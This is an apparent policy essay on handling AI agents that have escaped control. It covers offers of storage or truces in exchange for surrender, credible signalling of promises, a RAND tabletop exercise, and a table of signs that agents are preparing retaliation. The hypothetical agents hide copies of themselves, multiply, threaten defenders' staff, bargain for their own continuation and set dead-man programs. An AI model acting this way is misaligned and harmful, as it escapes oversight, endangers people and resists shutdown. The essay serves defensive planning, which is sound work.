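There is little record yet of how developers treat the models they retire. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for a way to share its thoughts. This suggests that a developer may do more than it promised. But Opus 3 was popular and had not attacked anyone, so an agent that had shut down a hospital could reasonably expect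 less generous treatment.

A government can also damage its record of keeping promises by breaking those it made to leaders who gave up weapons. Cebul and colleagues describe how Muammar Gaddafi sought assurances that the United States would not seek regime change before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme. The United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened militarily in 2011. A model trained on accounts of this might be less willing to surrender in return for a promise.

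### Objections to making offers

Offering agents a reward for surrendering could give them a reason to escape in the first place. Defenders can limit this by offering less than the agent would have had if it had behaved, and by keeping the reward out of later training. They should also avoid rewarding an agent for each hidden copy it reveals, since it could make more copies to collect more rewards. An offer of storage meets these conditions better than an offer of money. Even a small reward might still tempt an agent that expects its developer to replace it soon.

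A harder objection to answer is that agents cannot check whether a promise is real. Developers often test models with invented situations, so a rogue agent could suspect that an offer was another test or a trick to find its servers. Redwood Research suggests that developers could adopt a marker only they can produce and never lie to a model when using it. A digital signature could serve the same purpose outside the company. It would prove who made the offer, but not that the company would keep its promise or that other defenders would respect it.

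*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon over long-term promises. In a takedown, an agent might give up its access to one hospital, and the defenders might leave one of its servers running for another day. Each step would risk little and give both sides some evidence about whether to take the next. But the defenders could never be sure that an agent had revealed every copy of itself, so they would have to keep looking even after it seemed to surrender.

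Agents that defenders tolerate may also grow stronger. If 1,000 agents double every month, a six-month truce leaves 64,000 of them, probably with more money and better access. Salib and Goldstein reply that giving AIs rights increases the danger only if an AI starts out moderately powerful and uses its rights to become so powerful that it neither fears nor needs people. They also suggest that AIs should lose legal protection if they use their wealth to become more capable of harming humans.

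They argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because, without rights, conflict with such an AI is almost certain anyway, so a truce can at worst delay it. That argument is weaker for a few thousand agents on rented servers, because defenders might be able to remove them without a fight. Offering to store the agents avoids the problem, because stored agents cannot earn money or multiply. Any offer that leaves agents running should have an end date and a limit on their numbers that defenders can check.

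### How officials reacted in RAND's exercise

The people running a takedown may not stick to careful choices like these in the first hours of an emergency. Smith and colleagues ran their exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The players, who included analysts and current and former officials, acted as senior advisers to the US president.

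In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading through systems around the world. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives better so they could try to communicate with them.

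These reactions could reinforce each other in a real crisis, because officials who fear another attack act more harshly, and harsher action leaves the agents with fewer alternatives to attacking. The exercise could not test this, because the agents followed a script regardless of what the players chose. It is evidence only about how officials might behave after agents have killed people.

The players' first problem was working out who was responsible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but would have wanted China's help against a rogue AI. A reprisal by agents could therefore do far more damage than the agents intended if a government blamed another country for it. Some players suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others warned that this could wreck equipment needed for the response and increase the damage.

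The players did agree on some precautions they would want no matter who was responsible, including better defences for critical infrastructure, plans to isolate compromised data centers, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Defenders could similarly prepare offers before a takedown by deciding what they are willing to promise, who has the authority to promise it and where an agent could send a reply. Officials under pressure are unlikely to work this out from scratch, particularly if they do not know whether anyone is receiving their messages.

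### Signs that an estimate is failing

A planner who expects little retaliation should decide in advance what evidence would change that view. Each of the signs below could have a less alarming cause than imminent retaliation.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A threat that describes access only the agents should have | They are trying to deter the takedown | A criminal has the same access |
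| Intrusions into systems with no use except damage, such as a water plant's controls | They are preparing a strike | They collect any access they find |
| A change of targets soon after a removal | Retaliation, or the loss of an agent that restrained the others | They are moving to whatever servers remain |
| Searches for the names and addresses of defenders' staff | They are preparing to threaten or harass people | They want to impersonate a colleague |
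| Programs that act unless an agent regularly resets them | Automatic retaliation | Automatic recovery |
| Messages that describe the removals as a deliberate campaign | They understand what is happening and may prepare for the next wave | They are repeating a news story |

How much a sign should change the estimated chance of a reprisal depends on how much more often it appears before reprisals than in takedowns that provoke none. For example, if the estimate is 2%, and intrusions into control systems occur before 40% of reprisals but in only 5% of other takedowns, then seeing one raises the estimate to 14%. Not seeing one lowers it only to about 1.3%, so the absence of intrusions is weak reassurance.

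The right response depends on which sign the defenders see. If agents are entering a water plant's controls, the defenders should cut that access first, even if they have to pause all other removals. If the agents change targets after losing a coordinator, the defenders can wait to remove more coordinators until someone has read the remaining agents' messages. Pausing also carries a risk, because agents that made a threat might conclude that it worked. The defenders can reduce this risk by scheduling pauses from the start, so that stopping for two days after each wave of removals looks normal.

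To recognise a change in the agents' behaviour, defenders need to compare it with what the agents were doing before. The US advisory on ALPHV lacked this comparison. Defenders who start counting intrusions by type of victim several weeks before the first removal can make it within days.
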